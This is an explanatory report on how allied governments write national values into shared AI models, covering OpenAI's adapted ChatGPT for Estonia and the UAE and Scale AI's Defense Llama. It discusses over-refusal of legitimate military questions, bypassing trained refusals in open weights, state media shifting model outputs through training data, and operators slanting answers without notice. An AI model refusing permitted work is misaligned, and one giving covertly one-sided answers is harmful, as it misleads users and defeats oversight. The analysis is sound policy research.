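# Whose Values Go into AI Models Shared among Allied Governments

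## What it means to write national values into a shared model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers build one in two broad stages. In pretraining, they train it on a very large body of text to produce a general model, called the base model. In post-training, they shape its behaviour by fine-tuning it on example answers and adjusting it with ratings of better and worse ones, until it answers consistently and declines some requests. Both stages set the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and train it further without the developer's help.

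Many governments now want AI models to follow their own law, military doctrine and social norms, yet few of them build the models that their officials and citizens use. A ministry may rent a chatbot from a foreign company, or an army may retrain a model whose weights an ally's company has published. The result is a national version, meaning a model that one country, or a company working for it, has adapted from a shared base. Its value specification is the written rules and priorities for its behaviour, together with the training or settings that implement them.

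### Where a state's rules can enter

A state's rules can enter a model at six layers.

| Layer | Who can change it | Can an outsider see it? | Does it travel with a copy of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of pretraining data | The developer of the base model | Only if the developer publishes the data, which is rare | Yes |
| Continued pretraining | Anyone with the weights, suitable text and enough computing power | Only if the adapter publishes the data | Yes |
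| Post-training | Anyone with the weights; for a closed model, the vendor | In part: some developers publish their rules, few publish the training examples | Yes, though the recipient can train over it |
| System instructions | Whoever operates the service | Only if the operator publishes them | No |
| Output filters | Whoever operates the service | Seldom | No |
| Contract or usage policy | The parties, or the licensor | Public licences, yes; government contracts, often not | The legal duty may; the means of enforcing it do not |

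Two allies might want to share a model even though their speech laws conflict. One makes it an offence to deny a genocide that its courts have recognised, and the other protects that denial as free expression.

The developer of the base model could delete pages that deny the genocide before pretraining starts. Every later copy, including the ally's, would have the same gap. The deletion would also hamper legitimate users such as teachers and prosecutors, who need a model that can recognise denial and explain what is false in it. Outsiders can rarely check such choices, because most developers who release weights disclose little about their data beyond its size. An exception is Apertus, a model family from Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre. Its developers excluded pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, filtered out toxic text and personal data, and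 published the scripts that rebuild the training set (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025).

A state can also affect this layer without any developer's consent, through what it publishes online. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched CulturaX, an open training dataset, for text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language part. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ran from about 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the term. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked official domains would miss most of the material. China is the best-documented case, but *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media from all 136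 countries in pretraining data.

Continued pretraining repeats the process on a finished model with new text. The first country could add its court judgments and its historians' accounts of the genocide. A modest amount of text can shift a model's answers. Waight's team took Llama 2 13B, an older open model with little Chinese in its training data, and trained it further on state-scripted Chinese news. After 6,400 examples, almost 80 per cent of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same events had a weaker effect. It is uncertain how far this figure applies to today's much larger models.

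In post-training, the developer would write examples in which the model declines to argue for denial and sets out the historical record, and then reward similar answers. Apertus has an unusually complete public record of national values in post-training. Its developers drew up a Swiss AI Charter of eleven articles, informed by constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and consensus-building. They set aside 72,698 prompts on which answers depend on ideology, and had another language model grade candidate answers against the charter. In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, 97.3 per cent of the answers that took a side agreed with the articles. High agreement was likely, since few people would object to "Preventing Harm" or "Respectful Communication", and a speech law that divides allies would be a harder test.

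Post-training has side effects that matter to later recipients of a model. *Value Drifts* (2025) traces a model's values mainly to fine-tuning on example answers, and finds that the usual preference datasets change those values little because the preferred and rejected answers express similar values. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on survey answers from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in controlled proportions. On the questions covered in training, the models became more one-sided than their data. A second round of fine-tuning on a balanced mix removed this lean, but a common form of training on paired preferences with the same mix left most of it in place. The lean also passed to "student" models trained on the first model's output, even when that output contained no explicit opinion questions.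 An ally could therefore pick up a partner's values by training on the output of the partner's model, without copying its weights.

System instructions are text that the operator of a service puts in front of every conversation. They can differ between the two allies, so an instruction not to deny the genocide could apply to users in only one country. The instructions that the Apertus team recommends for chatbots condense the charter and add local details, such as writing German without the letter ß. Anyone who downloads Apertus can delete these instructions, and the model then follows the charter only as far as post-training has built it into the weights.

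An output filter is a separate program that screens an answer before it reaches the user. It too could block denial in one country alone, but outsiders have trouble telling whether the filter or the model blocked an answer. In *Thomson*, a technical report from the information company Thomson Reuters, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) left closed commercial models out of an adversarial safety test because undisclosed guardrails stand between the public service and the model. Someone who copies the model's weights does not get the filter, and can often defeat trained refusals as well. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested Apertus for weapons knowledge with its refusals bypassed because they held that an open release cannot rely on refusals alone.

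Finally, a contract could oblige the vendor to apply the speech law, or forbid customers from using the model for denial. Contract terms can influence national projects even when they have nothing to do with values. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments written partly by developers of Singapore's and Switzerland's public models, reports that Meta's first Llama licence barred commercial use. That was one reason Singapore trained its first model from scratch.

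A rule trained into the model's weights still applies when the model is copied or run offline, but it applies to both allies, including the one whose law rejects it. A rule in the instructions or filters can differ by country, but whoever operates the service can remove it without telling anyone.

### Four routes by which states come to share a model

Which layers a government can change depends on how it obtained the model. In the most familiar arrangement, a company adapts its own model for a government and keeps the weights, as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT for Estonia and the United Arab Emirates. Lu and colleagues describe several versions of this arrangement. A government can pay per use over the internet, rent a dedicated copy in a cloud it has approved, or license a company's base model and do the post-training itself in a secure facility. The last option gives the government real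 power over the model's behaviour, but the company does the pretraining in every case.

A company can instead release open weights, which others download, run and retrain. Taiwan took this approach in 2023 with TAIDE, a version of Meta's Llama trained further on Taiwanese government and media text. Chavez (2024), in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, reports that Taiwan spent $7.4 million on the model, partly to offer an alternative to Chinese chatbots, which Chinese law requires to adhere to "core socialist" values. Developers can also start with a model from an unfriendly country. Thomson Reuters retrained Qwen, a Chinese open model, to follow a public constitution that anyone may reuse and amend. The large version of the retrained model scored 97.3 out of 100 on the company's test of political neutrality, against 51.5 for the original. Chen and colleagues, who describe the work, concede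 that they had no control over the original model's training data and cannot guarantee that the retrained model fully adheres to the constitution.

Armed forces can also exchange models directly, as Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States do under their AUKUS security partnership. The receiving force may then get a tool with another country's doctrine trained into it.

In the remaining arrangement, partners train a base model together, and each then adapts it. Project Tapestry, a consortium effort, follows this plan, and the European Union's Open Euro LLM project also aims to produce multilingual models for local fine-tuning. Joint training means the partners have to debate values earlier. The pretraining data will affect every national version, so they have to agree on it before building any of them.

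### Why governments want national versions, and why few build alone

Officials usually discuss these projects under the name of sovereign AI, a term with several meanings. Chavez uses it for a policy of developing and controlling models, computers and data domestically. *Sovereign AI* (2025) divides it into four pillars (data, computing infrastructure, control over models, and the embedding of local languages and values) and treats it as a matter of degree. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes it from two narrower terms: data sovereignty concerns jurisdiction over personal and government data, and cloud sovereignty concerns where a service runs and who has access. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) cites the chipmaker NVIDIA's sales pitch to governments, that sovereign AI will codify "your culture, your society's intelligence", and warns that such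 rhetoric can serve an extractive model of data labour. In its broadest sense, the term covers any AI over which a state claims control, whether of data, computers, model or rules of behaviour. A state can have one of these forms of control without the others, as when it runs a foreign model on a domestic server and controls the computer but not the pretraining data.

The motives vary, as do the definitions. Chatham House, the London policy institute, lists national values alongside national security, economic growth, better public services and bargaining power between the United States and China. One worry among US allies is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities compel US-headquartered companies to hand over data stored abroad. Cultural errors are another reason. When a user asked a trial model from Taiwan's national academy for the date of National Day, it gave 1 October,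 which is China's National Day. Its developers blamed unexpected uses and the model's tendency to invent facts. Chavez thinks training data from China probably made such mistakes worse.

Fear of losing access has grown since June 2026, when Washington ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models and the company disabled them worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a Stanford FSI memo from a workshop held that month, records that reactions abroad centred on an American "kill switch". It suggests that most countries want "AI agency", the ability to make choices in their own interest, and consider full self-sufficiency out of reach.

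Adapting an existing model takes far less computing than training one from scratch. Lu and colleagues report that training the larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters, took about 6 million processor hours on 4,096 chips. Switzerland could attempt this because it had just opened a public supercomputer. Singapore's SEA-LION team adapted a Llama model of the same size to Southeast Asian languages in about 76,000 processor hours, roughly an eightieth as many, though the chips were not identical. The team had trained its first small models from scratch, partly to learn how. It then gave up doing so because leading models were growing faster than a government project could match with the text it could lawfully use.

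Published prices for a single training run understate the cost of developing a model. Thomson Reuters estimates its final run at under $450,000 and the whole development at about $40 million, most of it for reusable research, infrastructure and experiments. Skilled staff are also scarce, and a model can fall behind within months. Buying is faster and needs little hardware, but it leaves the government exposed if the vendor raises prices, alters the model or suspends the service. Lu and colleagues recommend no single approach and expect most governments to combine building and buying, with commercial models for routine work and more control where the stakes are high. Neither Singapore nor Switzerland requires its agencies to use the national model. Adapting an existing base model is the affordable middle option, but it means accepting pretraining choices that another company or state has made.

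### Three questions for every case

A ministry, a vendor, a university team or a consortium may write the rules. A government may supply the text of a rule while a company decides how to turn it into training examples, which leaves the company much room for judgement.

*Who wins when partners' rules conflict?* No single set of weights can satisfy both allies on the speech law above. Some developers also set red lines, which they say no customer or government may change, and these can override both partners' rules. The supplier state, whose law governs the company, may ultimately decide whether the model runs at all.

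Ownership is a poor guide to a model's behaviour. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026), which compares models with United Nations voting records, finds that a domestic firm's model may not match its own government's positions. It advises governments to test models against their actual policy documents. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the balance of answers about the war in Ukraine shifted with the language of the question in all three models it studied, so an English-only test would have missed the shift. A ministry that rents its model can test only the final answers, after any filters have been applied, and has to repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes something.

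## ChatGPT adapted for Estonia and the United Arab Emirates

Estonia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have both arranged for adapted versions of ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI. Estonia asked for a chatbot that suits its schools. The UAE, according to one person who worked on its version, also hoped for a chatbot that follows the monarchy's political line. OpenAI has published one policy on how far it will adapt ChatGPT to a country, and the Emirati request is much harder to reconcile with that policy than the Estonian one.

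### The programme and the localization policy

OpenAI (2025) announced OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 as part of Stargate, its data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI offers to help partner countries build data centres, provide their citizens with a customised ChatGPT, and set up national start-up funds with them. In return, the partners invest in Stargate. OpenAI aimed for ten projects in the first phase and coordinates the programme with the US government, whose export policy shapes such deals. The offer was for countries that would "prefer to build on democratic AI rails", and OpenAI defined democratic AI as, among other things, preventing "government use of AI to amass control". OpenAI said little then about how the customised ChatGPT would behave, except that it would suit each country's language and culture and respect "future global standards".

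OpenAI set out firmer rules on 6 February 2026 in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*. The company proposes adapting ChatGPT to local languages, accents, laws and norms. The only pilot it names is in Estonian schools, but it says it is exploring others.

The policy's main limit is that, in the consumer version of ChatGPT, localization may affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". Where a law requires OpenAI to leave something out, OpenAI is to tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. OpenAI also promises to mark anything it adds.

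### Who outranks whom in the Model Spec

The policy is based on OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave and that OpenAI trains them to follow. The version of 27 October 2025 sorts instructions into five levels of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher level.

| Level | Who sets the rule | What can override it |
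|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages that can differ by product or by type of user | Root rules and OpenAI's own system messages |
| Developer | A customer building a service on OpenAI's models; the Spec adds some defaults | Root and system rules; developers can also replace the defaults |
| User | The person typing; the Spec adds some defaults | Any higher level; users can also replace the defaults |
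| Guideline | OpenAI, as a weak default | Any of the above, even a hint from context |

A government that builds a service on OpenAI's models, or hires a company to do so, would normally give its instructions at the developer level. Those instructions outrank instructions from the officials or citizens who use the service. OpenAI gives developers this freedom because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will be less competitive in an open market. This reasoning applies better to a shopping assistant than to a ministry, whose staff use the software their employer provides.

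OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists truthfulness and objectivity among the user-level defaults, which only an explicit instruction can override. The company wants any change of factual stance to be requested openly so that the change stays visible. But a developer can also make the request, and OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that users may not know what a developer has told the model. If a ministry orders such a change, the person reading the answer may therefore be unaware of it.

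### Red lines for every deployment, and promises for consumers

OpenAI applies three red lines to all deployments of its models, including those under OpenAI for Countries. Nobody may use the models to facilitate severe harms, including war crimes, torture, terrorism, child abuse, weapons of mass destruction, persecution and mass surveillance. Nobody may use them for targeted or scaled exclusion or manipulation, to undermine human autonomy, or to erode participation in civic processes. OpenAI also commits to safeguarding people's privacy when they interact with its models.

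OpenAI makes further commitments that cover only the products it offers directly to consumers, such as the ordinary ChatGPT. People should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and be able to learn the important rules behind a model's behaviour. OpenAI promises to disclose more when it changes that behaviour significantly, for instance because of local law. Localization should never override a principle above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance".

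OpenAI encourages developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow these consumer commitments but does not require it, reasoning that the commitments may not make sense in every case. Its general usage policies still apply.

National law can therefore override the rule about the balance of facts, and the rule may not apply to the versions that governments are most likely to buy. OpenAI also does not define legal compliance in that passage, so the legal exception could cover a regulator's informal request as well as a statute.

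The Spec has changed several times since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in December 2025 added principles for users aged 13 to 17, and another in August 2026 clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises. A larger revision on 29 October 2026, described in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, regrouped the guidance under five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

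The revision made few changes to the rules on localization. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged". The legal-compliance exception is in the red-line section, so it remains too.

Two smaller changes could still matter to governments. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI now puts more weight on avoiding violations of "applicable laws" when explaining the purpose of root rules. Newsroom America reports that the company has also added a default of following relevant social norms. When a model is used in many countries, someone has to decide whose laws apply and whose norms are relevant. A government could cite either change to support a stricter national version.

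### The school pilot in Estonia

The Estonian project began with an agreement for OpenAI to supply the government with ChatGPT Edu, a version for education systems, and access to its models for building other software. The AI Leap Foundation leads the work with Estonia's Ministry of Education. Shah (2026) reports in *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program* that officials decided to change how teachers teach because students were already using chatbots for homework and officials considered a ban impractical. The pilot is for 10th and 11th graders. Estonia developed its specialised chatbots with both Google and OpenAI, so it depends less on one supplier.

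OpenAI describes the adaptation as "incorporating local curricula and pedagogical approaches". In February it did not specify whether it had done this through post-training, through system instructions or by giving the model Estonian teaching materials to consult. The method matters because Estonian officials could inspect and edit instructions far more easily than changes to the model's weights made in training. Some of the adaptation also happens outside OpenAI. At a hackathon under the Estonian president's name, about 30 teams built classroom tools with help from OpenAI mentors, including a mathematics feedback coach and a science tutor.

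By May 2026 the deployment had reached more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI still listed "localising the tools" as a task for the next phase, so the Estonian version was probably at an early stage. OpenAI, AI Leap, the University of Tartu and Stanford were studying how AI affects learning among those students. OpenAI promised to publish the findings, but its May update included no learning results for Estonia. For some other countries, the update reported teachers' opinions. In a Slovak university survey, for example, more than nine in ten educators said they felt more productive. Such surveys measure satisfaction and would not show whether a national version had changed what students learn about a disputed subject.

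So far, the localization policy has been easy to follow in Estonia. Matching algebra exercises to a national syllabus doesn't alter the balance of facts. History would be harder, because a curriculum also determines which events get attention, and that choice can bias an account even if every sentence in it is true.

Estonia is an odd example for OpenAI to use. Students there get ChatGPT Edu through their school system, so it looks like an organisation's subscription. If OpenAI classes it that way, the rule against changing the balance of facts is only a recommendation for the one pilot that the policy describes. Estonian students are still protected by the under-18 principles, which OpenAI treats as safeguards on top of its hard safety rules.

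### The version for the UAE government

On the day OpenAI published its policy, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate, on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). OpenAI officials confirmed that the version was for the country's government. People familiar with the work said the version would accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions.

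The claim about the monarchy's political line comes from one unnamed person who worked on the project. It describes what the UAE hoped for and does not establish that OpenAI agreed. The two sides were still working out details, and Albergotti expected a model fluent in the local Arabic dialect that "may come with content restrictions". OpenAI planned to make the changes through post-training because training a new model would cost too much.

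G42 is close to the Emirati state. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the national security adviser, and he leads the country's biggest sovereign wealth fund. OpenAI also has money at stake. MGX, an investment vehicle that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was seeking a further $50 billion when the story appeared. In Estonia, OpenAI deals with an education ministry and a foundation, whereas in the UAE its partner has close ties to both its customer and one of its investors.

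OpenAI's business with Abu Dhabi has since grown. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four agreements that Altman signed there on 2 November 2026. In one project, the emirate's government converts its policies and regulations into a form AI systems can read, and OpenAI's models help officials check permit and certificate applications against them. A pilot already covers food imports. The computing takes place in data centres inside the UAE. Under a separate five-year deal, the G42 subsidiary Inception42 will supply OpenAI's models to public bodies, companies and schools across the country. In *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026), a senior official dates the partnership to early 2026, about when Semafor ran its story.

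It is unclear whether OpenAI and G42 finished the tuned ChatGPT, dropped it or merged it into these later projects. The permit system is a different kind of product, which gives the model the state's rules as documents. Each assessment can be traced to the rule behind it, and officials make the final decision. An applicant who disputes a refusal could ask which regulation the system applied, whereas someone who suspects that post-training has given a chatbot a political slant has no comparable record to request.

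### One question in two versions

To see how the rules would work, suppose someone in Abu Dhabi asks in Arabic for the main arguments for and against letting citizens elect the country's president, whom the rulers of the seven emirates now choose from among themselves.

The person might first use the global ChatGPT, which OpenAI intends to keep offering in the UAE. If no law restricts the answer, it may use formal Arabic and the rulers' titles, but it should present the same arguments, with about the same weight, as an answer to the same question in Tallinn.

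Suppose an Emirati law forbids material favouring a change in the system of government. The legal exception then applies, so ChatGPT may leave out the arguments for elections, but it must add a notice that it has removed political material because of Emirati law. Readers will know that something is missing and can look for it elsewhere, but the balance of facts has still changed, because the remaining text is a case for the current system.

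OpenAI could instead refuse to answer the question at all. In Albergotti's hypothetical example, a user asks about gay rights and ChatGPT replies that the request violates that country's law. A refusal is less informative than a partial answer but less likely to mislead. The February policy does not cover a law that bans the notice as well as the content, and a government serious about censorship might well pass one.

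An official who puts the same question to the government version could get a quite different answer. Suppose the operator has instructed the model to present the government's position on constitutional matters and omit arguments against it. This developer-level instruction outranks the user-level default of objectivity. If OpenAI treats the product as an organisation's subscription or a developer's service, the consumer commitments do not apply either. The official could receive a fluent, one-sided answer with no notice that it was slanted. If the slant came from post-training, there would be no instruction for an auditor to find.

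The three universal red lines would still apply, and the one against manipulation is the most relevant. Whether it rules out the answer in the example depends on the task. A ministry may reasonably want an assistant that drafts speeches in line with its policy, as a human press officer would. But the official in the example asked for both sides, received one, and had no way of knowing that the other was missing. That is much closer to manipulation, especially if the same model later serves schools or the public. OpenAI decides what counts as manipulation, and it has a commercial interest in the result.

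OpenAI responds to such worries by saying that users can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience. An Emirati official who did so would find the global ChatGPT, without any content that Emirati law requires it to omit. The official would at least see notices that something was missing.

### For and against localization within limits

OpenAI's case rests on the alternatives for a government that cannot build a leading model: accepting a foreign one unchanged, settling for a weaker one, or buying from a supplier with no published limits. In its 2025 announcement, OpenAI presented its programme as an alternative to authoritarian AI that would "consolidate power". On this view, Emirati users are better off with a ChatGPT that openly marks what it omits for legal reasons than with no ChatGPT or a rival that censors without notice.

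OpenAI also argues that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society. OpenAI makes this point about instructions in general, but it also applies to countries. An American company has little mandate to decide which Emirati or Estonian laws should be obeyed, and American technology firms have long removed content to comply with local law.

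Critics can reply that a chatbot tuned to repeat a ruling family's political line is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own definition of democratic AI, which involves preventing governments from using AI to amass control. Each country's legislature also decides how narrow the legal exception is. Governments that most want to censor can usually pass the laws they need, so the exception is weakest in the countries where users most need protection.

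Albergotti expects governments to find AI models much harder to control than social media. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, users find ways around restrictions, and people under strict censorship can switch to open models that run on a phone. This may reassure people who worry about censorship, but it does little for an official whose employer chooses the software. Unpredictability also makes it harder for OpenAI to keep a localized model within the company's limits.

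Mowshowitz makes the more general objection that many of the latest Spec's new examples have "overdetermined answers", so they do not teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. The official's question about elections is difficult because a customer's legitimate wish for a loyal assistant conflicts with a user's wish for a fair answer.

OpenAI's argument is fairly persuasive for the consumer product, where people can see that an answer is incomplete and compare it with other sources. It is much weaker for a version built for a government, because the company does not require disclosure in that case and users may have little choice about using the model.

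### What outsiders can check

OpenAI publishes the Spec with dated versions and a change log, so anyone can check whether a red line in the written rules has changed. In March 2026 it also released a small set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, present the set as a way to measure how well models follow the Spec.

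OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, because training can lag behind the text, teach something unintended or miss unusual situations. It reports that compliance has improved across successive models, though it attributes a small part of the gain to testing older models against newer rules. It also describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation". Readers can learn from it how a model should behave, but not what examples OpenAI used to tune a version for the UAE or Estonia.

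Outsiders can test the global ChatGPT fairly well. Researchers could send the same politically sensitive questions from the UAE and several other countries. They should use Arabic and English, because the study of answers about Ukraine found that the language of a question can change the answer. They would also need to ask each question many times to separate real differences from ordinary variation. If answers in the UAE regularly left out an argument that appeared elsewhere, with no notice in its place, OpenAI would have broken its promise.

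This method cannot test a version that only officials can use unless someone inside the government runs the tests or OpenAI opens the model to independent researchers. Scores for the general model would not be enough, because post-training for one customer can change the behaviour they measure. OpenAI could run its own scenarios on each national version, add questions about local politics and publish the results next to those for the global model. The comparison would show whether the balance of facts in the answers had changed, though it would not reveal the contract or the training data.

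## Defense Llama and the release of Llama to allied governments

OpenAI keeps the weights of ChatGPT, so Estonia and the UAE get only the changes that the company agrees to make. Meta releases its Llama models with open weights, under its own licence. In November 2024 the American company Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 tuned to US military doctrine, the official guidance on how the armed forces plan and fight. Over the following year Meta let allied governments use the standard Llama models for national security work. They could tune these models themselves, but Defense Llama stayed on US government systems.

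### How Scale AI trained Defense Llama

Military use of Llama requires an exception from Meta. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits using the model for military purposes, warfare or espionage, and the prohibition was still in the public text in August 2026. Clegg (2024) announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* on 4 November 2024 that Meta was making Llama available to US national security agencies and their contractors.

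Scale unveiled Defense Llama the same day. According to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users*, Scale had tuned the model over the previous year, and some military staff were already using it on classified networks. Scale described the project as a collaboration with Meta, so Meta had presumably agreed to it before announcing the exception.

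According to Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024), the training data included military doctrine, international humanitarian law (which limits how wars may be fought) and policies meant to align the model with the Defense Department's guidelines for armed conflict and its ethical principles for AI. Scale called the dataset "vast" but did not give its size or publish a sample.

Scale used two training methods. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect questions and the answers they want. A training program goes through each answer piece by piece and adjusts the model's weights to make the next piece more likely. After enough examples, the model gives similar answers to new questions. Scale used this method to train the model on doctrine, law and policy.

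Reinforcement learning with human feedback usually starts with people judging the model's answers. The developer trains a second program to predict those judgements, then trains the model to produce answers that the program rates highly. Dan Tadross, then Scale's head of federal delivery and a Marine Corps reservist, told DefenseScoop that Scale used human feedback to set the model's tone. People looked at a response and supplied the one they would have preferred. Scale built many of its examples from the intelligence agencies' existing style guides.

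On this account, Defense Llama learned to write like an intelligence analyst from human feedback, and its legal and doctrinal content came mainly from fine-tuning. *Value Drifts* traces most of a model's values to the fine-tuning stage. The government had written the doctrine and policy, but Scale's team turned them into training examples, and outsiders cannot see what the team included or left out.

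### Why Scale wanted fewer refusals

Commercial developers train their models to decline many questions about warfare because the general public uses them. Tadross thought this was sensible for public chatbots, but the models kept refusing on classified networks, where only approved officials could use them. An officer planning an exercise might "slam the laptop closed," as Tadross put it, after a model told them to seek a diplomatic solution.

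He showed DefenseScoop the difference by putting the same questions to Defense Llama and to another commercial model. One question was which munition to use against a hardened structure near a civilian facility. The other model's reply was an apology that the question was outside its scope. Defense Llama gave a long answer listing factors to consider, including the distance to civilian facilities. The other model also refused to describe the tactics Iran had used against coalition forces, although much of that is public knowledge. Scale chose both questions, so the demonstration did not show how common such refusals were.

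Scale had a reasonable case for removing the base developer's refusals. The law of armed conflict allows attacks on military targets and requires planners to take precautions for civilians, and a model that refuses to discuss an attack cannot help with the precautions either. The case against removing the refusals is that they are among the few limits in a military model that the armed force did not choose for itself. Without them, restraint depends more on the officers who use the model and on what the new training taught it.

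### The advertised answer about attacking a building

Scale's website showed a hypothetical user asking which guided bombs an F-35B fighter could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while minimising collateral damage. In the sample answer, Defense Llama suggested three bombs weighing 500 to 2,000 pounds. The Intercept, an American news site, showed the exchange to experts on munitions and targeting, who all judged the answer too flawed to be useful.

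Trevor Ball, a former US Army explosive ordnance disposal technician, found factual errors in the answer, including a 500-pound penetrating bomb that the United States does not have. He also faulted the question, because the user had asked for a particular kind of bomb and for the destruction of the building, which excluded the weapons normally chosen to limit collateral damage. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said that the munition is only one of many factors in protecting civilians. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs the consultancy Armament Research Services, thought the answer would be more dangerous if a non-specialist used it, because a non-specialist would be less likely to question the errors.

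Scale replied that the image was meant only to show that a model customised for defence can respond to military questions. The company said it was "ridiculous" to treat a hypothetical example on a website as the output of the deployed model. It added the caption "for demo purposes only" after The Intercept's enquiry.

Scale was right that the experts had judged an advertisement. The Intercept had no access to Defense Llama, and in the live demonstration the model mentioned considerations missing from the website. But Scale had picked the example to promote its product, and outsiders had little else to judge it by. The experts' criticism of the question also matters for any military model, because a model trained to refuse less often will not necessarily learn to challenge a badly framed question. A competent targeting officer would have asked what the building was and why the user wanted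 that bomb.

### EdgeRunner 20B and later military models

Llama 3 is now an old model, but the business of adapting models for the US military has grown. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026), the Pentagon awarded Scale a $500 million contract in May 2026 to sift data and support decisions, five times the value of a deal from the previous September.

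The best-documented successor to Defense Llama comes from EdgeRunner AI, an American start-up founded by veterans. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, October 2025) describes a military model based on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The military model is small enough to run on a good laptop without a network connection, so a unit can use it when communications fail or when its data is too sensitive to send elsewhere.

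The team trained it on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites, which it prepared mainly with language models. One model summarised each document, another used the summary and a passage to write questions and answers, and a third accepted, repaired or discarded the results. This method can transfer political lean as well as doctrine, since Liu and colleagues found that such a lean can pass between models in hidden ways. The EdgeRunner team did not report a test for such effects.

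It compared the finished model with GPT-5, then one of the leading closed models, on four new test sets. Each model answered at three levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it reasons before answering. In the table, a win or loss for EdgeRunner 20B means the difference was statistically significant.

| Test set | Questions | How the team made it | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
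|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | With AI help; Army officers checked it | Tie | Tie | Win |
| Combat medicine | 446 | With AI help; Army officers checked it | Tie | Tie | Loss |
| Cyber operations | 142 | A former Army cyber expert wrote it | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | With AI help; Army officers checked it | Loss | Win | Win |

Three wins, seven ties and two losses are a strong result for such a small model, but error rates differed widely in some of the ties. On the cyber test at medium effort, EdgeRunner 20B's error rate was 39 per cent higher than GPT-5's, but this counts as a tie because 142 questions are too few to rule out chance. On the general knowledge test, which gives firmer evidence, the model made about 5 per cent fewer errors than GPT-5 at medium effort. A language model built on Llama 3.3 graded all these answers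 against the reference answers.

The tests mainly measure knowledge. A model could score well on all four and still go along with an unlawful order, because the team did not design any of them to test that. FitzGerald and colleagues named refusals as a next step and said their models must also adhere to the laws of armed conflict and rules of engagement. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) followed with three benchmarks that measure how often models refuse legitimate military questions. EdgeRunner has also moved into agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) describes a product that former operators and other experts trained on military tasks.

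The Pentagon has also sought fewer refusals from larger developers. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that calls for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the phrase, and the Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI contains it. A government lawyer had first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The matching passage in a later agreement on classified networks is fully redacted, so any terms on refusals there are not public.

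### What Meta offered the allies

In November 2024 Meta extended its exception to similar agencies and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which form the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States. NDTV pointed out that Israel was not on the list. In September 2025 Kaplan announced in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* that Meta was adding France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and the institutions of NATO and the European Union.

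These governments can download Llama, fine-tune it on their own secret data and run it on classified systems or on devices in the field. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says the company cannot see what users put into a downloaded model or what comes out, unless they send it to Meta or publish it.

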